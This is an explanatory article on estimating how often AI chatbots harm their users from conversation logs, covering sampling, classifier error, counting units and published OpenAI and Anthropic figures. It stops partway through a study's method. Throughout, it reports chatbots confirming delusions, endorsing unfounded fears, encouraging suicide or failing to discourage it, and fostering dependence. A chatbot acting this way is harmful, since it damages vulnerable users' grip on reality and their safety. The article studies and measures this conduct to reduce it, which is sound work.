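# Measuring how often AI chatbots harm their users from conversation logs: sampling, labelling reliability and replication

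## What conversation logs can show about harm

A conversation log is the stored text of a user's exchange with a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, plus details such as the date and the model. AI companies and outside researchers use these logs to estimate how often conversations show signs of harm to the user, such as a delusion that the chatbot encourages, talk of suicide, or a habit of handing over one's own decisions. The result is usually a prevalence, meaning the share of a stated population of messages, conversations or users that shows a stated pattern in a stated period. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) gives estimates of this kind for ChatGPT, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives similar estimates from 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The headline figures in both are well below one percent,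 and rates that low are hard to measure.

### What a log holds and what it lacks

Outside researchers often use public collections of logs, which differ in what they contain. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a demonstration site in 2023, has the text, the model's name, the language and some automatic moderation scores. *RAW* (2026), a paper on chatbot refusals, points out that the dataset has no timestamps or user identifiers. Researchers therefore cannot use it to follow a person or a month-by-month trend. WildChat comes from people who shared their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models. It also includes the time, the exact model version and a hashed IP address, a scrambled form of the user's network address.

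A hashed address does not reliably identify one person. Several people can share a network, and one person's address can change in the middle of a conversation. *WildChat* (2024), the paper behind the collection, acknowledges this problem. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use develops over time, dropped 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations that probably came from shared networks, but still treats its results about individual users with caution.

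Companies know more about their own users. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had each user's country, subscription plan, self-reported age and date of first using ChatGPT. But they still counted accounts, and one person may have two. OpenAI also can't see what the same person types into another company's chatbot, such as Claude.

The bigger gap is what happens outside the chat. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* is about ChatGPT users who describe their delusions. The wait in the headline happened outside the chat, so a log would include it only if she later typed it in. Sharma and colleagues looked for users who had acted on a chatbot's distortions, but could count only those who mentioned it in the same conversation, so they regard their figures as a likely lower bound. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM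 Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) had the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, but confirmation of the real-life events still had to come from journalists and interviews.

The text can also mislead about the person who wrote it, since a novelist and someone in danger can type the same sentence. A labeller therefore finds indicators, which are features of the text that suggest harm or risk without proving it. For this reason, in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper from Microsoft, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues count eight behaviours in the chatbot's replies rather than trying to detect harm. These behaviours include claiming to have emotions and presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships. They argue that a single affectionate reply may be harmless, while a long run of them may not be. This approach seems sensible, but converting a rate of risky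 replies into a rate of harmed people requires evidence from outside the logs.

### Why people want a rate as well as cases

Cases show that a harm occurs and how it unfolds, but not how common it is. Moore and colleagues found delusional thinking in 15.5% of their participants' messages. The 19 people entered the study because they reported harm, so that share describes their logs and can't be applied to chatbot users in general. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers many more people, with 185 first-hand and second-hand reports, but it has the same limit because nobody knows how many users had nothing to report.

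Yearly counts of reported incidents don't show how often using AI systems leads to harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that these counts also depend on how readily people report incidents and how much they use the systems. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025.

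A sixfold rise sounds alarming. But Chatterji and colleagues put daily ChatGPT messages at 451 million in June 2024 and 2,627 million in June 2025, which is 5.8 times as many. On those two facts alone, harm per message may not have moved. (The comparison is rough. ChatGPT is one chatbot among several, three of the twelve entries were safety tests, and press attention may have grown too.)

Mengesha and colleagues want analysts to define four things before counting: who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts, and over what period. In their chatbot example, analysts would look at conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and count how many per year include the chatbot encouraging them or failing to discourage them. Outsiders can find some of the bad outcomes in newspapers, but not the total number of such conversations, which is the denominator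 of the rate and is recorded in the companies' logs.

That is a large part of the critics' complaint. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, attributes much of the public's ignorance to deliberate opacity by the companies. A harm rate would also be useful to the companies, because without one they can't tell whether a new model or safeguard changed anything in real conversations.

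Individual cases are still necessary. Moore and colleagues developed their list of 28 patterns by reading the logs of people who had come to harm, and it is hard to see how else researchers would learn what to count.

### From stored conversations to a percentage

Between the stored text and a published figure lies a chain of steps, each with its own way of failing.

| Link | What the researcher does | What can go wrong |
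|---|---|---|
| Population | States which users, product and dates the figure covers | People at risk fall outside it |
| Sample | Draws messages, conversations or users from that population | Some kinds of conversation have a better chance of selection than others |
| Codebook | Writes the definitions, severity levels and examples for each label | The definition fits something other than the harm in question |
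| Labels | Has people or an AI model apply the codebook | The labeller misses true cases and flags false ones |
| Error correction | Measures the labeller's mistakes on items that people have labelled, and adjusts the count | The human labels are wrong, or come from a different kind of conversation |
| Estimate | Computes the share and a margin around it | The margin covers only part of the uncertainty |
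| Interpretation | Explains what the share means | Readers take a sign of risk for harm done |

Careful work at one stage of a study does not correct a flaw at another. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18, which was reasonable in a study of what adults use ChatGPT for. In a study of suicidal talk, the same rule would exclude teenagers like the 16-year-old whose parents, as Mills Rodrigo recounts, sued OpenAI in 2025, and labelling the remaining conversations carefully would not make up for their absence.

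News coverage can misinterpret a study's results. Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* reports that one in 1,300 Claude conversations led to "reality distortion". Sharma and colleagues measured how often conversations had the potential to lead to it, a difference the article mentions many paragraphs later.

### A language model as labeller

In small studies, people label the conversations themselves. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes Anthropic's system for analysing conversations in bulk, explains why this is impractical inside a company. Users send millions of messages a day, many of them private, and some would distress whoever had to read them. A language model can read them all cheaply. The paper's example run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each.

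An automated labeller of this sort is called a classifier, and a language model needs no special training to act as one. The researcher gives it a prompt containing the codebook, the text to label and the required form of the answer. Chatterji and colleagues, for instance, asked a model whether the user's last message seemed likely to be related to paid work, gave an example of each answer, and allowed only a 1 or a 0. They included the ten preceding messages, because a message such as "10 more" means nothing alone, and cut each message at 5,000 characters, because very long inputs can make the labels erratic. Nobody on the team read the users' messages. To check the prompt, they ran it on public WildChat conversations and compared the output with human judgments.

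*Safety Nudges* (2026), which proposes warning users during a chat, gives a model the transcript, a list of harm categories and decision rules. The model returns a category, a short reason, a risk level of low or high, and the passages that support the label.

Some researchers have a model score each message, then choose the cutoff for a match. Moore and colleagues had a model rate from 0 to 10 how well each message matched each code. For most codes, they counted a score of at least 7 as a match. For codes about self-harm and violence they required at least 9, which means fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The count depends on these cutoffs, which researchers have to choose because the conversations don't determine them.

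The model's answers also vary from one run to the next. Akpinar and colleagues asked it every question three times and took the majority answer. All three answers agreed for 86.8% of the labels.

To save money, researchers may first run a cheap classifier, called a screener, to select which conversations go to the main classifier. On WildChat, the screener used by Akpinar and colleagues cut calls to the expensive main model by 97.1%. The risk is that the screener may drop true cases, which the main classifier then has no chance to detect.

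### The basic measures of error

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 conversations, 10 of which are true cases, and the classifier flags 28.

| | True case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) | 28 |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives) | 970 (true negatives) | 972 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The true prevalence is 10 / 1,000 = 1%. Sensitivity, usually called recall in AI papers, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 8 / 10 = 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 970 / 990 = 98%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases, here 8 / 28 = 29%.

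This classifier labels 978 of 1,000 conversations correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would label 990 correctly. A researcher who published the flagged share as the rate of harm would report 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%. The 20 false alarms come from a small error rate applied to a very large group of harmless conversations.

Precision falls as cases become rarer. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In a million conversations with 100 true cases, the classifier above would produce 80 true positives and 20,200 false positives. Its precision would fall from 29% to 0.4%, although its sensitivity and specificity would not change.

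Checking the 28 flagged conversations by hand will identify the 20 false alarms but not the two missed cases, which are among the other 972. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own tests on outside data. They checked only flagged replies, so they can estimate precision on that data but not recall or prevalence.

### Sampling error and measurement error

The 1,000 conversations are a sample from a much larger store, and another sample might have held 6 true cases or 15. Researchers express this sampling error with a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. The method used to calculate a 95% interval would capture the true share in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For 10 cases in 1,000 conversations, with perfect labels, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8% by the Wilson method, a standard formula for shares. With a hundred times the data, or 1,000 cases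 in 100,000 conversations, it is about ten times narrower, from 0.94% to 1.06%.

Measurement error is the gap between the share that the labeller flags and the share that is really there, and more data leaves it untouched. Run the same classifier on larger and larger samples from a population whose true rate is 1%:

| Conversations | Flagged | 95% interval for the flagged share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 | 1.9% to 4.0% |
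| 100,000 | 2,800 | 2.7% to 2.9% |
| 10,000,000 | 280,000 | 2.79% to 2.81% |

With ten million conversations the researcher has a superbly precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Human labellers produce the same kind of error. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), a study of harmful model responses, reports a label check in which one person marked 161 prompt-response pairs as harmful, a second person marked 103, and an AI model marked 163. The first person's labels give a harm rate 56% higher than the second's, and collecting more pairs would not settle who is right. The near match between 161 and 163 is only weak evidence that the first person and the model agree, since they could have flagged different pairs.

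It is easy to read too much precision into published intervals. Sharma and colleagues give an interval of 0.045% to 0.052% for one of their rates, but warn in the same paper against treating the results as high-precision estimates. The interval accounts only for sampling error. At a rate that low, wrongly flagging one in every 5,000 harmless conversations would account for about two fifths of the figure.

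## Deciding what to count and per what

Logs contain indicators of harm but seldom the harm itself, so researchers have to choose which indicators to count and whether to count them per message, per conversation or per user. Either choice can change the published rate severalfold, even if users' experiences stay the same.

### Four possible targets

In one example from Sharma and colleagues' codebook, a user hears clicks from a smart TV, sees the screen flicker and thinks a neighbour is spying through it. The chatbot answers that this is absolutely possible, treats the clicks as telltale signs and advises unplugging the set immediately. Suppose the user also writes that he is terrified and, later in the same chat, that he has moved out because of the spying. A labeller could count any of four things in this conversation.

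| Target | What the labeller looks for here | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The user's distress | He says he is terrified | Whether the chatbot made it worse |
| A risky reply | The chatbot confirms the spying without evidence | Whether he believed it |
| A potential for harm | The chatbot confirms the fear and he doesn't question it | Whether his beliefs or actions changed |
| Harm that the text shows to have happened | He says he moved out because of it | Anything he didn't mention |

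Distress can be easier to see in a log than in person. Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided in ChatGPT for months while her parents, best friend and therapist did not know how ill she was. Labellers still need rules for what counts as distress. Under Sharma and colleagues' codebook, a serious illness in the family counts even if the user doesn't mention being upset, but typos and broken sentences alone do not.

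Risky replies are easiest to study when researchers write the user's side themselves. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combines five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and mania, with six things a user might want from the chatbot, such as hearing that their symptoms are normal, to create 30 simulated users. The researchers know each one's vulnerability, so they only have to score the chatbot's messages. With real logs, a labeller has to judge both sides from the text, and the result also depends on which users are in the logs.

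### Disempowerment potential and its severity levels

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so they mainly measure disempowerment potential, the potential for this to happen in a given conversation. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls access to medicines and knows more than the patient. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether it happens depends on what the doctor does.

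They rate three kinds of potential on a four-level scale.

| Level | Reality distortion | Value judgment distortion | Action distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The chatbot is accurate and corrects misunderstandings | It helps the user work out their own values | The user makes the decisions |
| Mild | It lets minor errors pass | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values | The user asks for input on small decisions |
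| Moderate | It validates questionable beliefs | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user regularly hands over significant decisions |
| Severe | It confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information | The user systematically hands over moral judgment | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

The labeller decides the level mainly from how often the pattern occurs and how much is at stake, then adjusts for how confident the chatbot sounds and whether the user pushes back. One instance in every five to ten messages counts as high frequency. High stakes include medical treatment and financial decisions involving more than $10,000. Role-play doesn't count as reality distortion if the user knows it is role-play.

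This scale rates the severity of the exchange, not of its consequences, which may be much larger or smaller. A conversation in which a user asks "Do you think I'm a good person?" more than 40 times is rated severe, even if nothing comes of it. One in which a chatbot flatly tells a student to give up art for engineering is rated moderate, though the advice could affect the rest of the student's life. A conversation can also receive a severity rating when the chatbot has done nothing wrong. If a user keeps pressing for verdicts on small matters, the rating can be mild even if the chatbot responds well every time.

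Severe reality distortion also covers more than delusions. In one of the codebook's examples, the chatbot encourages a user who plans to invest their life savings because the phases of the moon seem to predict the price of Bitcoin. In another, a user suspects their husband of poisoning them, and the chatbot urges them to leave without checking. A labeller can't know whether the husband is a poisoner, so the label is about the chatbot's unsupported confidence. The rate for this category therefore shouldn't be read as a rate of "AI psychosis".

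The researchers rate four "amplifying factors" separately: treating the chatbot as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability. They expected these to make disempowerment more likely but don't count them as disempowerment.

### Actualized disempowerment

If a conversation has moderate or severe potential, Sharma and colleagues also have a model look for markers that the disempowerment actually occurred, which they call actualized disempowerment. The required markers differ by type:

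- For reality distortion, the user must say that they acted on a false belief ("I booked the flight") or that they are now convinced of it.
- For value judgment distortion, the user must have adopted a value because of the chatbot and later regret or disown it.
- For action distortion, the user must have acted on the chatbot's guidance and then express regret or resentment, or recognise that the action did not reflect their own judgment.

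Polite agreement such as "That makes sense" isn't enough, and neither is a plan that begins "I'm going to". These strict rules are sensible because people often agree with chatbots without changing their lives.

The rules for counting a distortion as actualized are stricter for actions than for beliefs. Action distortion requires regret, so a user who sends a break-up message written by the chatbot isn't counted if the regret comes a month later. A user who announces a new belief in a conspiracy theory is counted as a case of reality distortion immediately, with no regret required. The paper reports more actualized reality distortion than action distortion and no actualized value judgment distortion, but this ranking may partly reflect the definitions.

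### Why missing markers prove little

A labeller checking for these markers can answer yes, no or unknown, and unknown is the default. Only a yes adds to the published count, so the uncounted conversations include many where nobody can tell what happened.

One reason is that a user may express regret only in a later chat, which the labeller reads separately, or may never return. A log can include a user's suicidal thoughts but not their later death. Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, and Hawaii Public Radio reports that her family learned of the chats only months later, when her best friend looked through her laptop.

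User satisfaction is poor evidence that no harm occurred, because some users don't realise that anything is wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that most users with actualized reality distortion expressed continued belief, not regret. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with actualized reality distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* draws on first-hand and second-hand reports instead of chat logs. It records loss of insight (the person no longer recognises their beliefs as a symptom) in 22% of the 95 first-hand reports and 60% of the 90 second-hand ones. The two sets of reports cover different cases, and relatives may be more likely to report the worst episodes, so the gap doesn't measure how much harm users fail to mention. Still, a person who has lost insight is unlikely to type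 "I can't believe I thought that was true".

Suppose harm follows 1,000 of a million conversations, and 10% of the affected users mention it in the same conversation. A perfect labeller would find 100 cases and report a rate of 0.01%, when the true rate is 0.1%. If the share who mention it rose to 15% the next year, the reported rate would rise by half with no change in harm. Researchers can't learn this share from logs alone. They would have to contact the users, and Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews for future work.

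### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published two estimates for each of three areas, one as a share of users and one as a share of messages.

| Area | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% show possible signs of a related mental health emergency | 0.01% show such signs |
| Suicide | 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential planning or intent | 0.05% contain explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent |
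| Emotional reliance | 0.15% show potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% show such attachment |

All six figures describe the user's side of the conversation. They don't show how often ChatGPT replied badly or how many people came to harm.

OpenAI's two suicide figures use different definitions. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes suicidal thoughts and indirect hints. Under the broader definition, the share of users would be at least 0.15% and probably higher.

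The three groups can overlap, because one person can show signs of both suicidal intent and emotional reliance. If no user is in more than one group, the share of users in at least one is the sum of the three figures, 0.37%. If the groups overlap as much as possible, the share is 0.15%.

OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, cut replies that fell short of its policies by 65% in conversations about mental health, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. It doesn't give the rates in real traffic before or after the update, so a 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research projects at OpenAI, had already complained that companies prefer to publish material that makes them look in control of the problem (quoted in Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*). Publishing the size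 of an improvement without the remaining failure rate fits his complaint.

The post gives compliance scores from tests, including 91% for conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* nevertheless reports that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time, a figure apparently derived from that score.

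News reports also mixed up the categories and units. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) includes suicidal thoughts in the 0.07% figure, which covers only psychosis and mania. The news site DIGIT reported 0.05% of messages as 0.05% of conversations.

OpenAI warns that its estimates "may change materially" as it refines its taxonomies (its term for codebooks) and methods, and as users change their behaviour. It adds that small differences in measurement can greatly affect such low rates, and that future figures may not be comparable with these. For example, its taxonomy for psychosis also covers milder signs, such as isolated delusions, and moving the line between those and an emergency would change the 0.07% estimate even if users stayed the same. The post gives no sample size or margin of error for the six figures.

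OpenAI's later publications give other kinds of numbers. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but has no new prevalence estimates. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) gives a measure of use, reporting that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relayed OpenAI's claim that, in tests using long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies, up from 86% for an earlier model.

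The same month, Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI had released its first report on teen use. A report on teenagers can't by itself update an estimate for all users. In August 2026, Hawaii Public Radio still applied the old 0.15% to 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. The calculation is correct, but the result holds only if the share had not changed since the previous autumn.

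### Per message, per conversation or per user

Moore and colleagues collected logs containing about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users. If a labeller flagged only one of these messages, the rate would be 0.0003% of messages, 0.02% of conversations or 5.3% of users, depending on the unit.

A rate per message gives the most weight to people who send the most messages. In these logs the median conversation has 14 messages but the mean is about 82, so a few very long conversations contain many of the messages. A message is still a useful unit for studying replies, since each reply is a separate chance for the chatbot to get something wrong.

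A rate per conversation gives a two-line recipe request and a month-long exchange equal weight. It also depends on how people divide their chats. A conversation in which the user asks 40 times whether they are a good person gets a severe rating under Sharma and colleagues' codebook. If the same user asked once in each of 40 conversations, a labeller reading them separately would probably rate each one mild or none, so none would count towards the severe rate.

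Converting a rate per message into a rate per conversation requires knowing how the flagged messages are distributed across conversations. If 1,000 conversations of ten messages each contain five flagged messages, the rate per message is 0.05%. The rate per conversation is 0.1% if all five are in one conversation and 0.5% if they are in five different ones.

A rate per user is closest to what most people want to know. It needs a rule for how many flagged messages make a flagged user, and OpenAI doesn't state one for psychosis or emotional reliance. Some arithmetic gives an idea of what its figures imply. Spread over 800 million weekly users, the 2,627 million daily messages that Chatterji and colleagues counted for June 2025 come to about 23 messages per user per week. (The two numbers come from different months, so this is rough.) Then:

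flagged messages per flagged user = 23 × (share of messages flagged ÷ share of users flagged)

For psychosis or mania, this is 23 × 0.01 / 0.07, or about 3.3 messages a week. Because OpenAI rounded its percentages, the true figure could be from about 1.5 to 5.3. The same calculation gives 4.6 for emotional reliance. It doesn't work for suicide because the two definitions differ.

If one flagged message is enough to flag a user, the chance of wrongly flagging someone also rises with the number of messages they send. Suppose a labeller wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and its errors are independent. Someone who sends 23 harmless messages in a week then has about a 0.23% chance of being wrongly flagged, which is higher than any of OpenAI's three user rates.

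Researchers must also decide which messages, conversations or users belong in the denominator. If 100 of 10,000 conversations involve a suicidal user, and the chatbot replies dangerously in five of those 100, the rate is 0.05% of all conversations but 5% of those in which this failure could occur. Adding 10,000 conversations about code would halve the first rate without changing the second, so the second is much more useful for judging a safeguard.

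### From a week to a year

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Of those, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Rounding alone means the first figure could be anywhere from 520,000 to 600,000, since any share from 0.065% to 0.075% would be reported as 0.07%.

These are weekly figures, and the number of people affected in a year depends on how often the same people are flagged. If the same 800 million people use ChatGPT every week and the weekly share stays at 0.07%, 560,000 people are flagged each week. Over 52 weeks, that adds up to 29.1 million user-weeks, each being one person flagged in one week. Dividing that total by the average number of weeks in which an affected person is flagged gives the number of people affected in the year.

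| Weeks flagged per affected person | People affected in a year | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 52 (the same people every week) | 560,000 | 0.07% |
| 17 | 1.7 million | 0.21% |
| 4 | 7.3 million | 0.91% |
| 1 (new people every week) | 29.1 million | 3.64% |

The same weekly figure could therefore mean a yearly share anywhere from 0.07% to about 3.6%. Both extremes seem unlikely. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* reports a median symptom length of four months, or about 17 weeks, in the 84 cases where it was known. The table includes 17 for that reason, but those cases came from people who reported harm, and someone with symptoms may not show signs of them in a chat every week. OpenAI could settle this by counting how many of one week's flagged accounts it had also flagged in earlier weeks.

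### Counting topics instead of harms

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) has a much larger headline figure because it counts what it calls affective conversations, in which people sought things like interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic role-play for emotional or psychological reasons. The company began with about 4.5 million conversations from its Free and Pro plans and removed those about writing stories, blog posts and similar content. It then identified 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the original sample. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

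These categories are topics, and a conversation can belong to any of them without showing a sign of harm. The 2.9% can include both someone planning a career change and someone in despair. The counselling category also includes mental health professionals using Claude for paperwork. Comparing the figure with OpenAI's 0.03% of messages therefore can't show that Claude's users are a hundred times more attached to their chatbot.

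In its study, Anthropic compared the tone of users' first three messages with that of their last three and found that coaching, counselling, companionship and advice conversations tended to end slightly more positively. It calls the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring. I find it less reassuring, because a user may sound happier with every message as a chatbot keeps confirming their grandiose beliefs. People also tend to describe a problem at the start and discuss it more calmly later, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote.

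Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations. Whether that is too few depends on what users asked for, which the percentage doesn't measure.

Anthropic deliberately left out the reinforcement of delusions and extreme patterns of use. It also did not analyze the data by user, which it says made emotional dependence difficult to study. A person who turns to Claude for comfort every night would appear in its data as separate conversations.

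## Drawing the sample

Researchers usually label a sample of the conversations they want to describe, and the resulting harm rate applies only to conversations that could have been sampled. The logs may come from a company's own traffic, a public collection or users who donate their chats, and each source leaves out different people.

| Source | Who is in it | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Company traffic | Users of one company's product in the chosen period | Users of other chatbots, often business customers, and chats that the company no longer holds |
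| Public collections | People who used a free research site and agreed to share their chats | People who use only the ordinary apps or want their chats kept private |
| Donated logs | People who heard about a study and sent in their logs | People who don't think they were harmed, are ashamed or can't take part |

### Company traffic

Only the company that runs a chatbot can sample at random from everything people type into it, but the company usually excludes some conversations first. Tamkin and colleagues left out Anthropic's business customers, including everyone who uses Claude through its API, the interface that lets other firms build Claude into their own products. Sharma and colleagues also used only consumer conversations on Claude.ai. Neither analysis would therefore include the users of a companion app that another firm built on Claude, although they may be more attached to a chatbot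 than most people.

Conversations also disappear over time. Anthropic keeps Claude.ai chats for a limited period, so its researchers can't draw a fresh sample from an earlier year. Users can delete chats too, a limitation Sharma and colleagues don't mention. Someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote might well delete the conversation, and regret is one of the study's markers.

Anthropic keeps conversations longer if users have rated them with a thumbs up or down. Sharma and colleagues used these rated conversations to look for changes over time, but a rate calculated from them wouldn't apply to all Claude.ai traffic. Anthropic warns that people are more likely to rate a chat that stands out as very helpful or very problematic. The study's screener, which selects conversations for full labelling, passed 21.6% of 5,000 rated conversations and 7.35% of ordinary ones.

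### Public collections

The first full release of WildChat has 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, or about five per address, collected between April 2023 and May 2024. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations from 210,479 users. Outside researchers can analyse both without a company's permission, but the people in them aren't typical chatbot users.

WildChat's chatbots ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and required no account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests this may have attracted people with lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to push the model with explicit or prohibited content. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, also warns that the set-up may encourage sensitive or disallowed uses. About 22% of WildChat's conversations came from the United States, 16% from Russia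 and 10% from China.

The choice of collection can greatly change the measured rate. *WildChat* applies one automatic classifier for toxic content to several collections. The classifier flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a small sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to share. Because the classifier was the same, the 38-fold difference between WildChat and ShareGPT mostly reflects who was typing and what they chose to share.

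The datasets also differ in what people use the chatbots for. Tamkin and colleagues found that coding was common in every dataset they compared, but that WildChat had many requests to write prompts for image generators, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that tested the model's abilities and limits. Only 3.7% of WildChat conversations go beyond ten exchanges. Many of the worst cases that Sharma and colleagues describe ran for dozens or hundreds, so a study of WildChat could find few of them even if they were common elsewhere.

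Researchers often narrow these collections further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) began with WildChat's 478,498 English conversations (46% of the total). It then dropped those in which the chatbot immediately refused and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 at random from the rest. The sample is representative of what was left, but not of WildChat as a whole. For a study of harm, dropping explicit chats could remove people in sexual or romantic relationships with a chatbot.

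Automated traffic causes the opposite problem by adding conversations that no person had. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports huge spikes in the daily numbers of conversations and IP addresses late in a larger release of WildChat, and uses only data from before September 2024 to avoid most of them. Leaving this traffic in would enlarge the denominator and make harm look rarer.

### Random and stratified samples

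In a simple random sample, every conversation in the population has the same chance of selection, so the share of cases in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the population without any adjustment.

Drawing conversations at random works for estimating a rate per conversation but not a rate per user. Someone with 40 conversations has 40 times as many chances of appearing in the sample as someone with one. To estimate the share of users affected, a researcher should draw users at random and then examine all their conversations, or a fixed number from each user. Examining a fixed number makes it easier to compare light and heavy users, but it will miss some people whose only worrying conversation wasn't selected.

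In a stratified sample, the researcher divides the population into groups that don't overlap, called strata, and draws from each separately. This guarantees enough conversations from small groups. Sharma and colleagues drew more than 500,000 rated conversations month by month to compare the months. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* used a sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot users stratified by how many days they were active. That sample had many more people who used the chatbot often than WildChat did.

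Stratifying is also useful if harm is concentrated in certain topics. Suppose 10% of conversations are about personal matters and have a severe-harm rate of 0.5%, while the other 90% have a rate of 0.03%. The overall rate is 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 0.03% = 0.077%. A researcher who draws 50,000 conversations from each group would expect the following.

| | Personal | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all conversations | 10% | 90% | 100% |
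| Conversations sampled | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Cases found | 250 | 15 | 265 |
| Weight of each conversation | 0.2 | 1.8 | |
| Weighted cases | 50 | 27 | 77 |

Without weights, the rate would be 265 / 100,000 = 0.265%, more than three times the correct rate. Each conversation's weight is its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the sample. Personal conversations make up 10% of the population and 50% of the sample, so each counts as 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 of a conversation. The weighted total is 77, which gives the correct rate of 77 / 100,000 = 0.077%.

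The margin of error for the overall rate is only about 13% narrower than with a simple random sample of 100,000, because each of the 15 cases in the other group carries a large weight, and a few more or fewer would noticeably change the result. The main benefit is a good separate estimate for personal conversations, based on 250 cases instead of about 50.

### Sampling with a screener

A researcher often can't tell in advance which conversations are likely to be cases. The usual answer is two-stage sampling, in which a screener reads a large random sample and passes part of it to the main classifier. (Survey statisticians usually call this two-phase sampling, and use "two-stage" for drawing users first and then their conversations.)

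Suppose the screener processes a million conversations and passes 70,000 to a perfect main classifier, which finds 700 cases. The denominator for a population rate is still one million, which gives 0.07%. Dividing by 70,000 would give 1%, which is the rate among the conversations the screener passed.

The estimate of 700 / 1,000,000 = 0.070% is correct only if the 930,000 rejected conversations contain no cases. To check this, the researcher can send a random 20,000 of them to the main classifier. Each one gets a weight of 930,000 / 20,000 = 46.5, the number of rejected conversations it represents. If the classifier finds one case, the estimate becomes 700 + 46.5 = 746.5 cases, or 0.075%.

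That estimate depends heavily on a single conversation. Finding one case in 20,000 is compatible with about 1 to 260 missed cases among all the rejected conversations, and so with an overall rate of 0.070% to 0.096%. Checking more rejected conversations would narrow the range, but slowly. It's more efficient to check a larger share of those the screener almost passed, where missed cases are probably concentrated, and to give each of them a smaller weight to compensate.

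### How Sharma and colleagues sampled Claude.ai

The largest published study to use this design to look for signs of disempowerment is by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. It appeared in January 2026, and they later presented it at ICML, a major machine learning conference. They drew 1,499,397 consumer conversations at random from Claude.ai traffic between 12 and 19 December 2025. In a separate sample of 200,000 conversations from the same dates, 62% used Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22% used Claude Haiku 4.5 and 13% used Claude Opus 4.5.

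The analysis had four stages:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened every conversation and passed 110,233 of them, or 7.35%. It removed those with little relevance to disempowerment, such as purely technical work.
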